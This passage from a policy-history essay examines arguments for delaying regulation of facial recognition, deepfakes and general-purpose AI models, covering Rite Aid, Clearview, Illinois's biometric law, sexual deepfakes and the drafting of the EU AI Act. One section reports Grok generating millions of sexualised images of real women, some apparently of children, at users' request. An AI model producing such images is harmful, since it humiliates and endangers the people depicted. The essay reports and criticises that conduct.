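If the FTC was right, customers suffered because the system worked badly. A shop can throw out the wrong customer with quite a primitive system if its staff believe the alerts, so technology that is not good enough yet is a reason to worry about this kind of harm. Rosch had reasoned that a technology has to be advanced before it can injure anyone, which is plausible for a weapon but not for facial recognition in a shop.

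His promise of prompt action did not hold up well either. The settlement came eleven years after Rite Aid began using facial recognition. The company's secrecy may explain some of that delay, since it did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. But Reuters had made the matter public nearly three and a half years before the settlement. The FTC also had particular reason to watch Rite Aid, which had been under an agency order about data security since 2010.

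The FTC acted faster against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. It alleged that from July 2018 Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition without their permission, when the technology was on by default for most of them. Everalbum settled in January 2021, two and a half years after the alleged deception began. Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) calls the case the FTC's first enforcement action focused on facial recognition. Facebook had settled a broader case that also involved the technology in 2019, but that was still almost seven years after Rosch wrote.

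The Everalbum settlement required the company to delete the algorithms it had built from the photos but imposed no penalty. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, explained that the FTC could not seek penalties for a first offence of this kind because it had never turned its past decisions into a formal rule. An agency that plans to wait for misuse and then punish it may therefore need a rule in place first, a drawback of deferral that Rosch did not mention.

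### Voluntary guidelines and no federal law

Rosch lost the vote, so his dissent was not responsible for what followed. Congress passed no law on commercial facial recognition, and the executive branch tried to get companies and privacy groups to agree on a voluntary code. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, opened talks on the code in February 2014.

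After 16 months, all the privacy advocates who had participated throughout walked out. In their joint statement, which EFF (2015) published, they said they had asked, at a minimum, that people be able to walk down a street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. The industry representatives would not agree. If companies had thought such tracking was a distant prospect, they would have given up little by agreeing.

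The remaining participants finished their work in June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* "encouraged" companies to publish their policies and to let people control the sharing of their face data with outsiders. It called detailed practices "not feasible or practical" across so many uses, which is a claim about the difficulty of drafting rules, not about the technology. It also excluded security applications, including shoplifting detection, so Rite Aid could have followed the recommendations without changing how its stores used facial recognition.

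An advertising trade association welcomed the guidelines for what it called a "still-nascent technology", according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. By then, a website in Russia had been using facial recognition to identify strangers for four months.

In July 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2015) that no federal privacy law expressly regulated commercial use of the technology. GAO thought shops were mostly using it to guess customers' age or sex for advertising, but said that nobody knew how many security systems included it. Rite Aid was then in its third year of using facial recognition for security.

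GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) found that accuracy had improved greatly and that companies were using the technology in more ways. There was still no comprehensive federal privacy law, and GAO repeated its 2013 suggestion that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy protections.

### From laboratory tests to Clearview AI

Government tests give a fairly good record of the technical progress. In 1997 the best program failed to match 54% of pairs of photos of the same person, at a setting that wrongly matched one in a thousand pairs of photos of different people. Acquisti and colleagues note that the failure rate was 0.3% by 2010.

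Those tests mostly compared pairs of good photos. Searching a large database is harder, because every additional face adds another chance of a mistake. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran such searches on police photos of up to 12 million people. The best program failed to find the right person about 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The large drop between 2014 and 2018 came after developers switched to deep neural networks, a change GAO dates to around 2013. Neither Rosch nor Acquisti could have known about that in 2012, though Acquisti's forecast of steady improvement was much closer to what happened.

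Companies began trying to identify strangers by their faces soon after Rosch's dissent. An app called NameTag appeared in 2014, and its developer said it would match faces to online profiles, including dating profiles. It depended on having enough photos labeled with names, and there is little evidence that it worked well.

FindFace, which the Russian company NTechLab launched in February 2016, did work. It let anyone upload a photo and search for the person on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. A photographer used it to find the profiles of strangers he had photographed on the St Petersburg metro. Within weeks, other users were identifying women who had appeared in pornography and sending the evidence to their families. FindFace had launched a little over three and a half years after Acquisti's estimate of a "few years". PimEyes, a Polish search engine that finds other pictures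 of a face across the web, followed in 2017.

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, collected photos from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other sites without asking permission. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, when it had about three billion images and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its app. Hill later reported that investors and their friends had been using the app privately. In October 2018, for example, the billionaire John Catsimatidis saw his daughter having dinner with a man and used the app to identify him.

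Clearview's founders used better algorithms that were becoming widely available, so they did not need a scientific breakthrough. They were also willing to do what Google had refused to do in 2011. A forecast based only on technical obstacles could have missed this, because for some years the main obstacle was that large companies thought the product would damage their reputations.

### Police, immigration agents and camera glasses

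American police have used facial recognition since at least 2001, when the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, started. By the end of 2015 the FBI could search more than 411 million photos, but the GAO's *FBI Face Recognition Technology* (2016) warned that the bureau had tested accuracy only under very controlled conditions. In 2021 the GAO reported that fourteen federal agencies had used outside systems in criminal investigations, and that only one knew which systems its employees were using.

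In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a poor surveillance image. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States, and several more have followed.

Immigration agents now seem to make the most extensive use of facial recognition on the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had an app, Mobile Fortify, that lets an agent point a phone at someone and search government photos to identify them. Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026 over its immigration operations, and alleged that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

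Private individuals can do something similar with camera glasses. In October 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes and a language model, and showed that they could greet strangers on the Boston subway by name. Like the Carnegie Mellon researchers, they did not release the program. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add face identification to its glasses.

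Cities and states have passed most of the restrictions on facial recognition. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using it. Portland, Oregon, barred private businesses from using it in public places starting in 2021. By the end of 2024, about fifteen states restricted police use in some way, often by requiring a warrant or additional evidence. U.S. senators introduced a bill in 2019 that would have required companies to get consent. Neither that bill nor any of the proposed moratoriums on government use had become law by early 2026.

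### The early law in Illinois

Illinois legislated before Rosch or the FTC said anything on the subject. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act took effect in October 2008, less than eight months after a senator introduced the bill. The legislators were mainly worried about fingerprints. A company that let people pay for groceries with a fingerprint had gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know who would end up with their data.

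The act requires a private company to give notice and get written consent before it collects a fingerprint, an iris scan or a scan of "face geometry". It forbids companies to sell such data. People can sue a company that violates their rights, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Government agencies are exempt.

One reason the legislature gave for acting was that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known", which is more often used as an argument for waiting.

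Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of data, so legislators did not have to predict what companies would do with it. When Facebook began suggesting names for the people in users' photos in 2010, the act already covered the practice. But it was slow to have any effect, and hardly anyone sued under it until Facebook users in Illinois did in 2015. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $550 million, later raised to $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. In November 2021 the company shut the system down and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

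Clearview is a harder test, because it collected the faces of Illinois residents despite the act. But the act let residents respond quickly. They sued within days of the *Times* article, and by May 2020 Clearview was promising to cancel the accounts of its private customers and of everyone in Illinois. The state law also led to the nearest thing to a national limit on Clearview's business. In a May 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the country, and to do no business in Illinois, including with police forces, for five years.

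Clearview nevertheless kept its database, continued selling to police elsewhere, and has since collected tens of billions more images. It could not afford to pay damages to a separate group of plaintiffs, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company. As a result, people whose images Clearview had collected would profit if it did well. The threat of damages deters a rich company with a reputation to protect much more than it deters a start-up working in secret.

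The best evidence that the act changed behaviour comes from Everalbum, which treated its users differently depending on where they lived. From May 2018 it let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to turn on face recognition. It stayed on for everyone else, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Chopra attributed the difference to the state laws. This was only a partial success for Illinois, because Everalbum had switched the feature on for all its users in February 2017 and began offering the choice in the month when Europe's new data protection law took effect.

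CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reports that in 2015 Bedoya, one of the advocates who left the Commerce Department talks and later an FTC commissioner, also gave state laws as one reason most leading firms did not turn facial recognition on automatically. Texas's experience suggests that it matters who can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the state's similar law, and Texas did not sue Facebook's parent company until 2022. It won a much larger settlement, $1.4 billion, in 2024.

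### What the act cost

Most lawsuits under the Illinois act have not involved identifying strangers. Employers used time clocks that read fingerprints, often without asking workers to sign anything, and more than a thousand companies were sued. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs did not need to show harm beyond the violation, and in February 2023 it held that every scan counted as a separate violation. The defendant in the 2023 case, the hamburger chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion.

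That figure is hard to defend as a penalty for missing paperwork. The court suggested that the legislature might want to clarify the law. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company, and an electronic signature counts as consent.

Some companies withheld products from Illinois. Google did not offer residents a popular feature that matched their selfies to paintings, and Sony does not sell its robot dog there because it recognises its owners' faces. These losses are small, but there may be larger ones that nobody noticed, such as useful products that companies never developed.

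To some extent, these are the costs of legislating too early. Legislators did not anticipate a worker scanning a finger several times a day for years, and they might have set damages more sensibly if they had waited. But fingerprint time clocks were already on sale in 2008, and a more careful draft could have limited repeated claims then. The legislature also corrected the mistake within eighteen months of the White Castle ruling. That seems quite a good result by Collingridge's standard of choosing decisions that are easy to undo, although companies had already paid a lot in settlements.

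### Dating the claim and the capability

Rosch did not define the capability he thought was missing, so when it arrived depends on which use is considered. The times in the table are measured from his dissent in October 2012.

| Use | First demonstration (*d*) | First documented use or harm (*u*) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking shoppers against a list of suspects | Before 2012; casinos already did this | October 2012, at Rite Aid | None |
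| Naming strangers from a national social network | August 2011, on a small scale | February 2016, with FindFace in Russia | 3⅓ years |
| The same, in the United States | August 2011, on a small scale | October 2018, with Clearview | 6 years |

Rosch was wrong on the first row, though he had no way of knowing what Rite Aid was doing. He was right about 2012 on the other two rows, but wrong about the "near future" if three to six years counts as near, which it probably should for a legislature.

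The first binding rule, *r*, came in Illinois in October 2008, four years before the earliest of these uses and ten before the latest. The time without rules is therefore negative for private companies there, because the rule preceded the uses. Federal law still had no equivalent in early 2026, more than thirteen years after Rite Aid started using facial recognition and seven after Clearview's investors did. FTC orders are not a substitute, because each binds only the company that signed it.

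There was time for some deferral after 2012. A legislature as quick as Illinois's could have waited until mid-2015 and still had a law in place before FindFace, or until early 2018 and been ready for Clearview. Congress also had the warnings that make deferral reasonable: Acquisti testified in 2012, the GAO reported in 2015, and newspapers around the world covered FindFace in 2016. None of them led to a law. Even if Rosch had forecast the date exactly, nobody in Washington had committed to acting when it came.

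## Deepfakes, 2018 to 2026

The deep neural networks that improved face identification also let programmers put one person's face on another person's body. On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but by then the code was public and other programmers were improving it (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019).

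Politicians worried mainly that a fake video of a candidate would appear just before the 2020 presidential election. According to a 2019 essay for Future Tense, this fear, rather than the pornography people were already making, was "propelling Congress into action". The debate about whether to wait was therefore mostly about elections, and the people who urged patience turned out to be largely right about those. Fake sexual images got much less attention, although they were already harming people before anyone argued for waiting.

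### What a face swap needed in 2018

*The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) describes the design of the original program, which used three neural networks. One, the encoder, learned to reduce pictures of two people's faces to short codes that captured things like pose and expression. The other two, the decoders, each learned to turn one person's codes back into that person's face. To make a fake, the user encoded a frame showing the first person and gave the code to the second person's decoder, which drew the second person's face with the first person's expression.

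Making a deepfake took many pictures, a lot of computing and some skill. *Deep Fakes*, an article by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, mentions a *New York Times* reporter who tried a free program called FakeApp. He used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, but he made a better video with help from someone experienced. *FaceForensics++* (2019) used face images only 64 pixels wide, yet training was still so slow that its researchers published their trained models. *OGAN* (2020) reported a training time of several days on high-end processors.

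The limits were already easing by 2019, when one website could make a custom video from 250 photos in two days and prices on such sites started at $2.99. That August, Israeli researchers released a method that worked on any two faces without being trained on them, and a Brookings report concluded that cheap deepfakes would inevitably spread.

### The arguments for waiting in 2019

That January, Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued against legislation in a Techdirt essay, *Deep Fakes*. He called the technology "far from flawless" and pointed out that some fakes had glaring imperfections. He was making one kind of feasibility claim, that a capability exists but works badly.

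Westling's main argument was historical, though. In 1990, when Adobe released Photoshop, *Newsweek* warned that people would no longer be able to trust photographs. People learned to consider where a picture came from, newspapers adopted rules about editing, and no major law was necessary. Westling expected the same to happen with video. This argument doesn't depend on deepfakes looking unconvincing. *Submitted Statement for the Record* (Westling, 2019), his evidence to the House Intelligence Committee in June, described some fakes as "almost indistinguishable from authentic content" and reached the same conclusion. He thought people believe a video if it fits their views and comes from someone they trust, however realistic it looks.

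Other opponents of new laws relied even less on technical limits:

- Tom Barraclough and Curtis Barnes expected fakes to become better and more accessible in the near future, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Research on deepfakes released* (2019). They doubted that substantial new law was necessary, because at least 16 existing acts and guidelines already touched on the harms, as Scoop reported. They also worried about free expression.
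- EFF, the digital rights group, objected mainly on grounds of free speech to a bill that would have required labels on deepfakes. The bill included criminal penalties even where nobody had shown any harm. EFF also thought existing laws gave victims some options.
- CJR's *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019) repeated both objections, and added that it was unwise to legislate before the scope of the problem was obvious.

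CJR also quoted Joshua Benton, the director of Harvard's Nieman Lab, who predicted that deepfakes would have "almost no impact on the 2020 election". Benton was forecasting the technology's effect, not claiming that it did not work. Minh Nguyen, a computer scientist, made the plainest statement about feasibility in the Science Media Centre's *Deepfake and the law*, where he said that realistic video was "not easy for most people" to make. But he also called deepfakes potentially dangerous and thought fraudsters could use fake voices, and he did not offer the difficulty as a reason to leave deepfakes unregulated.

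Chesney and Citron predicted the opposite. They reasoned that a dangerous technology spreads slowly only if it depends on something scarce, as nuclear weapons depend on plutonium. Deepfakes depended on knowledge, which academics and companies wanted to publish, so the ability to make them was "sure to diffuse rapidly". They expected people to use deepfakes for sexual abuse and blackmail as well as in elections. They also described a "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake once people know about deepfakes.

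Citron expected deepfakes to spread rapidly, but in Stanford CIS's *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war*, she warned that one or two over-broad or ineffective bills could turn the appetite for a law into a backlash.

### What happened in elections

Benton was right about 2020. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that that year's fears about deepfakes did not come true.

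Kapoor and Narayanan had better data for 2024. They reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world, collected by the magazine *Wired*, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a copy of his own voice to greet voters. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that somebody could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for instance by hiring a video editor. They had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. *Wired* had probably missed some cases, but another tracker covering a somewhat longer period had only 133 entries.

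The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied in 2024, Vice reported. It counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. These counts don't measure how many votes changed, but a large effect seems unlikely with so few cases.

By 2024 the technology was no longer much of an obstacle to making a deepfake. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

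The forecast that deepfakes would matter little in elections stayed roughly correct after the technical limits of 2018 had gone, which suggests that those limits were never the main reason deepfakes had little effect. Westling's point about trust and prior beliefs explains the result better. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which studied influencers and political consultants, adds another reason. They mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations.

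American campaigns became much more willing to use AI-made ads in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 by May. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), it raised the count to at least 164 by early September. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the count had reached 220 by 11 October and that sponsors had spent $137 million on the ads. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran one in which his opponent, James Talarico, appeared to deface a Bible with crayon.

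Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, treats the ads as a failure in the midterms generally. Republicans sponsored most of the ads and lost badly across the country, but nobody knows how they would have done without them, so the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher, told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a fake can leave voters with bad feelings about a politician even if they know it is fake. There is still no good evidence that deepfakes have decided a major American election, but the prediction has less support now than it did in 2020.

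The liar's dividend arrived much sooner, in January 2019. Gabon's government had released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of public view for months after a stroke. He looked odd in it, and his critics declared it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as a sign that something was wrong. Ajder and colleagues, who advised on the case, report that forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation. If the video was authentic, this harm required public awareness of deepfakes but no working deepfake.

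### The sexual images

Ajder and colleagues worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In the summer of 2019 they found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the people in the pornographic videos they analysed were women. The four largest deepfake pornography websites had attracted 134 million views.

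The percentage is less reliable than the number of videos, because Deeptrace searched only the English-language internet and could easily have missed other kinds of deepfake by concentrating on pornographic sites and YouTube. But about 14,000 videos on pornographic sites is a large number, whatever share of all deepfakes they made up. The count probably also missed many of the worst cases. Nearly all the women in it were actresses and musicians, and people shared fakes of them publicly, while someone who makes a fake of a colleague or a former partner may send it only to people who know her.

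Private individuals were among the victims. In April 2018 a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub went viral, apparently because her work had offended the governing party, according to Knowable Magazine. She had to hide for her safety.

In June 2019, ten days after the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes, an app called DeepNude appeared. It turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, without thousands of pictures or days of training. A journalist exposed it four days later, and so many people tried to download it that the website crashed. The creators withdrew the app, saying the world was "not ready", but others copied the software and sold access for as little as $1 a photo.

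Even the paid version of DeepNude marked its images as fake, and people wanted them anyway, which is why the case for waiting worked so badly here. In his Techdirt essay, Westling conceded that pornographic deepfakes were appalling but suggested that the outcry would make the public more aware of the technology, "potentially stemming harms". Awareness protects voters because a fake has to deceive them to cause harm. It does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her, because she is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Poor quality is not much protection either, just as inaccurate facial recognition did not protect Rite Aid's customers.

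Security Hero, an American company, counted about 95,800 deepfake videos online in 2023, more than six times Deeptrace's figure, although the two may have searched differently. Still images probably became a bigger problem than videos, because an app could make one from any photo on social media.

Schoolchildren began using these apps on each other. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that boys they knew had circulated fake nude pictures of them. Similar cases came to light at schools in New Jersey and Texas within weeks, and in hundreds of South Korean schools the following summer. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, 15% of American high-school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected to their school.

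Then a general-purpose AI model let anyone with a social media account make such images. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photos the women had posted, and Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes images of people in bikinis and of people who may not be real, so it overstates the number of fake nudes of real women. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

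### How the election debate hid the other harm

CJR's article, published four days after DeepNude was exposed, did not mention sexual images. Westling's statement to Congress was entirely about disinformation, partly because the hearing was on national security, but the neglect of sexual deepfakes extended beyond that hearing. In October 2019, reporting Deeptrace's figures, Cox reminded readers that political deepfakes were a possibility for the future, while people were already using the technology to target and harass women.

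Some participants did raise non-consensual pornography. Citron told the House committee about Ayyub, EFF retold the story, and Barraclough listed such pornography among the uses that needed curtailing. But the debate was about whether voters would believe fake videos. People could easily mistake a forecast that deepfakes would hardly affect an election for a forecast that they would do little harm, which Benton had not said.

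With any technology that has several uses, "not yet" may be true of the use politicians fear most while victims of another use are already asking for help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* similarly warns that focusing on generative AI's misuse in elections can divert attention from its other harms.

### Laws on sexual images

Virginia acted first, in July 2019, by extending its ban on sharing nude pictures without consent to cover fakes. The law applies only if the person meant to "coerce, harass, or intimidate", so it is easy to defend in court but may not cover someone who makes fakes for money or amusement. Feeney (2021) opposed most deepfake bills in *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve* but welcomed Virginia's narrow focus. California gave victims the right to sue that October (Tech Brew, 2019), which helps only if the victim can find out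 who made the fake.

Congress did not pass a criminal law until April 2025, and the president signed it in May. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Elliston Berry was among those who campaigned for the law. She was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nudes of her, and Snapchat took them down nearly nine months later, after a senator's office intervened. EFF and other critics warned that people would misuse the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material.

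Britain is a good test of the claim that existing law was enough. A 2015 act had made it a crime in England and Wales to share private sexual pictures in order to cause distress, but it excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so it did not cover deepfakes. Parliament closed that gap with a law that took effect in January 2024. In June 2025 it also made it a crime to create such an image, but the government did not bring that offence into force until February 2026, after the Grok scandal had begun.

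The European Union has been slower. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, but gives them until June 2027. The EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026. These labels help voters, but they don't help people shown in fake nude pictures. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

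These laws show some signs of working. The largest website for deepfake pornography blocked British visitors in 2024, after the government announced that it would criminalise making such images. The site shut down in May 2025, days after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though its operators blamed the loss of a service provider. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 "nudify" websites in 2024, partly under state laws on deepfake pornography, and within a year ten had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

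Sharing sexual deepfakes was already a crime in the United States and England when Grok began producing them. The American definition is based on nudity and sexual conduct, so it does not clearly cover the many images that showed women in bikinis or underwear. A law against individual offenders also does little to stop a company from offering the tool to millions of people.

### Election laws in court

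Texas made it a crime in September 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. California banned deceptive fakes of candidates within 60 days of an election but, unlike Texas, exempted satire and parody. Feeney thought both laws violated the First Amendment, and Brookings doubted that California's would survive a challenge.

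In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign ad in which Kamala Harris appeared to mock herself. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal. California passed broader laws on election deepfakes that year, and Kohls challenged them in court. One extended the restricted period to 120 days before an election, covered fakes about election officials and voting machines, and required labels on parody. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

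In 2024, Texas's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring part of the election code that had made it a crime to disguise the source of a campaign message. The ruling did not concern deepfakes, but it suggests that the 2019 provision is vulnerable. That provision also did not stop the ads against Talarico, several of which PolitiFact was already describing in June 2026, months before its 30-day period began.

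Courts have been more willing to uphold laws on sexual images. Between 2019 and 2021, the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Texas upheld bans on sharing real sexual images without consent, largely because the bans protect privacy. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to fakes, which reveal no private facts, but a fake nude of a private person contributes nothing to public debate. The First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, so laws against election deepfakes are harder to defend.

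Most states have settled for disclosure. By October 2026, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required such ads to carry a label, according to Solender, but no federal law dealt specifically with them. Compliance is hard to judge. In May 2026, just under half of the AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* carried a disclaimer, but many states did not require one. Oregon was investigating a congressional candidate, Jonathan Lockwood, in what OPB (2026) called a test case for the state's two-year-old law. Labels do not stop people from dismissing real evidence as fake, known as the liar's dividend, and no law could do much about that without punishing people for disputing evidence.

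### The dates for each harm

The table measures lead times from Westling's January 2019 essay because it contains the clearest feasibility claim used as an argument against legislation.

| Harm | First demonstration (*d*) | First documented use or harm (*u*) | First binding rule (*r*) | Lead time | Time without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | November 2017 | November 2017 | July 2019 in Virginia; January 2024 in England and Wales; May 2025 in US federal law | None | 1⅔, 6¼ and 7½ years |
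| Deceiving American voters | July 2017, with a fake video of Barack Obama | February 2023, with a fake recording of a candidate for mayor of Chicago | September 2019 in Texas, for video only; January 2020 in California | 4 years | Negative in both states; no federal rule yet |
| Dismissing a real recording as fake | Not needed | January 2019, in Gabon | None | None | Still running |

Legislatures had time to wait before regulating election deepfakes. One that began work in 2021 could still have had a rule in place before the Chicago recording, and it might have drafted a better rule than California's.

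Congress had no time to prepare for sexual deepfakes, but its delay had little to do with how long a law takes to write. Senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and the president signed it 11 months later. Platforms had another year before their duties began, so the whole process took less than two years. A senator introduced the first federal deepfake bill in December 2018, and in 2020 Congress passed a law to fund research on detecting fakes. If Congress had started on a narrow bill like Virginia's in 2020, the rule could have been in force before the first school cases.

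## Generative AI in European and British law, 2021 to 2026

Laws on deepfakes apply to people who share particular images and to the websites that host them. Rules for companies that build general-purpose AI models are harder to write, because those companies don't decide how people will use the models. The European Union faced this problem in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law for all kinds of AI.

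The European Commission's draft AI Act put almost no duties on the builders of generative AI models. The drafting record suggests that this was not because the Commission expected the models to be unimportant for years, though it may look that way in hindsight. The British government, by contrast, openly argued for waiting in March 2023, when ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users.

### Why a model without a purpose fell outside the draft

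The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, according to Allen & Overy's *European Union* (2021), a law firm's summary. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Others, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, counted as high-risk and came with strict duties. Companies that offered chatbots mostly only had to tell people they were dealing with a machine.

The risk level depended on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company selling a program to rank job applicants had to test and document it and arrange for human oversight. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, could rank applicants too, but OpenAI did not sell it for that or any other particular purpose, so it did not count as high-risk. A start-up that built a ranking tool on GPT-3 had to meet all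 these requirements, even though it could not inspect the model or its training data.

The drafters knew that companies built products on models supplied by other firms. In one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, they asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate with the firms that used them. A month before the Commission published its draft, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were already using GPT-3.

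The gap therefore seems to have resulted from the Commission's design. European product-safety law usually attaches duties to a finished product and its declared use, and the Commission applied the same method to software. This method rests on the unstated assumption that a powerful model will reach the public only inside a specific product. Nobody offered that assumption as a reason to delay regulation, so it is not a feasibility claim, but events can still prove it wrong.

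### The drafts from 2021 to 2024

The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament both had to agree on the law. Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and wrote its first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The text made the gap an explicit exclusion. General-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements". A company that put such a system to a high-risk use would still be covered.

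Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the proposal's recital, which listed translation, question answering, and audio and video generation as examples of what general-purpose AI systems do. Companies were already selling most of these as services. The Slovenian text also added "generative AI systems" to its explanation of what AI is. The officials evidently had generative AI in mind when they excluded its developers, and they did not suggest that the technology was immature.

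After taking over the presidency, France reversed the exclusion in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the new text covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their builders some of the duties. The aim was to divide responsibility fairly, and because so many firms are involved in one product, the Council of the EU (2022) considered it "essential to clarify the role of actors" who contribute to it. ChatGPT came out six months later, so it cannot have prompted the change.

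The Council adopted its formal position on 6 December 2022. It kept general-purpose systems in the law but put off deciding what their builders would have to do. The Commission would decide within 18 months of the Act taking effect, after holding a consultation and considering technical feasibility and market developments. Builders could also avoid the duties by ruling out, in good faith, every high-risk use in their instructions.

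This is the closest any draft came to deferral on technical grounds, but the doubt was about how a company could comply rather than whether the models worked.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, on 30 November, after the governments had settled their text. Millions of people were soon using it to write essays and code. The tacit assumption of April 2021 had failed after 19 months, because OpenAI was now offering a model with no particular purpose directly to the public, with no start-up in between to carry the legal duties.

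The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with its own text, which regulated "foundation models" whatever people used them for. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models. Developers of generative models would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

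In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, which journalists obtained. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both firms had lobbied against the stricter rules. France was now resisting the kind of duties it had put into the text 18 months earlier.

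The three governments were arguing for deferral, but "un-tested" described the rules, not the models. They were unlikely to tell voters that their own start-ups' models did not work. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that they still did not support the presidency's approach days before the last round of talks, which began on 6 December.

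The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models with two levels of duties:

- Every builder must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Builders of open-source models are exempt from some of this.
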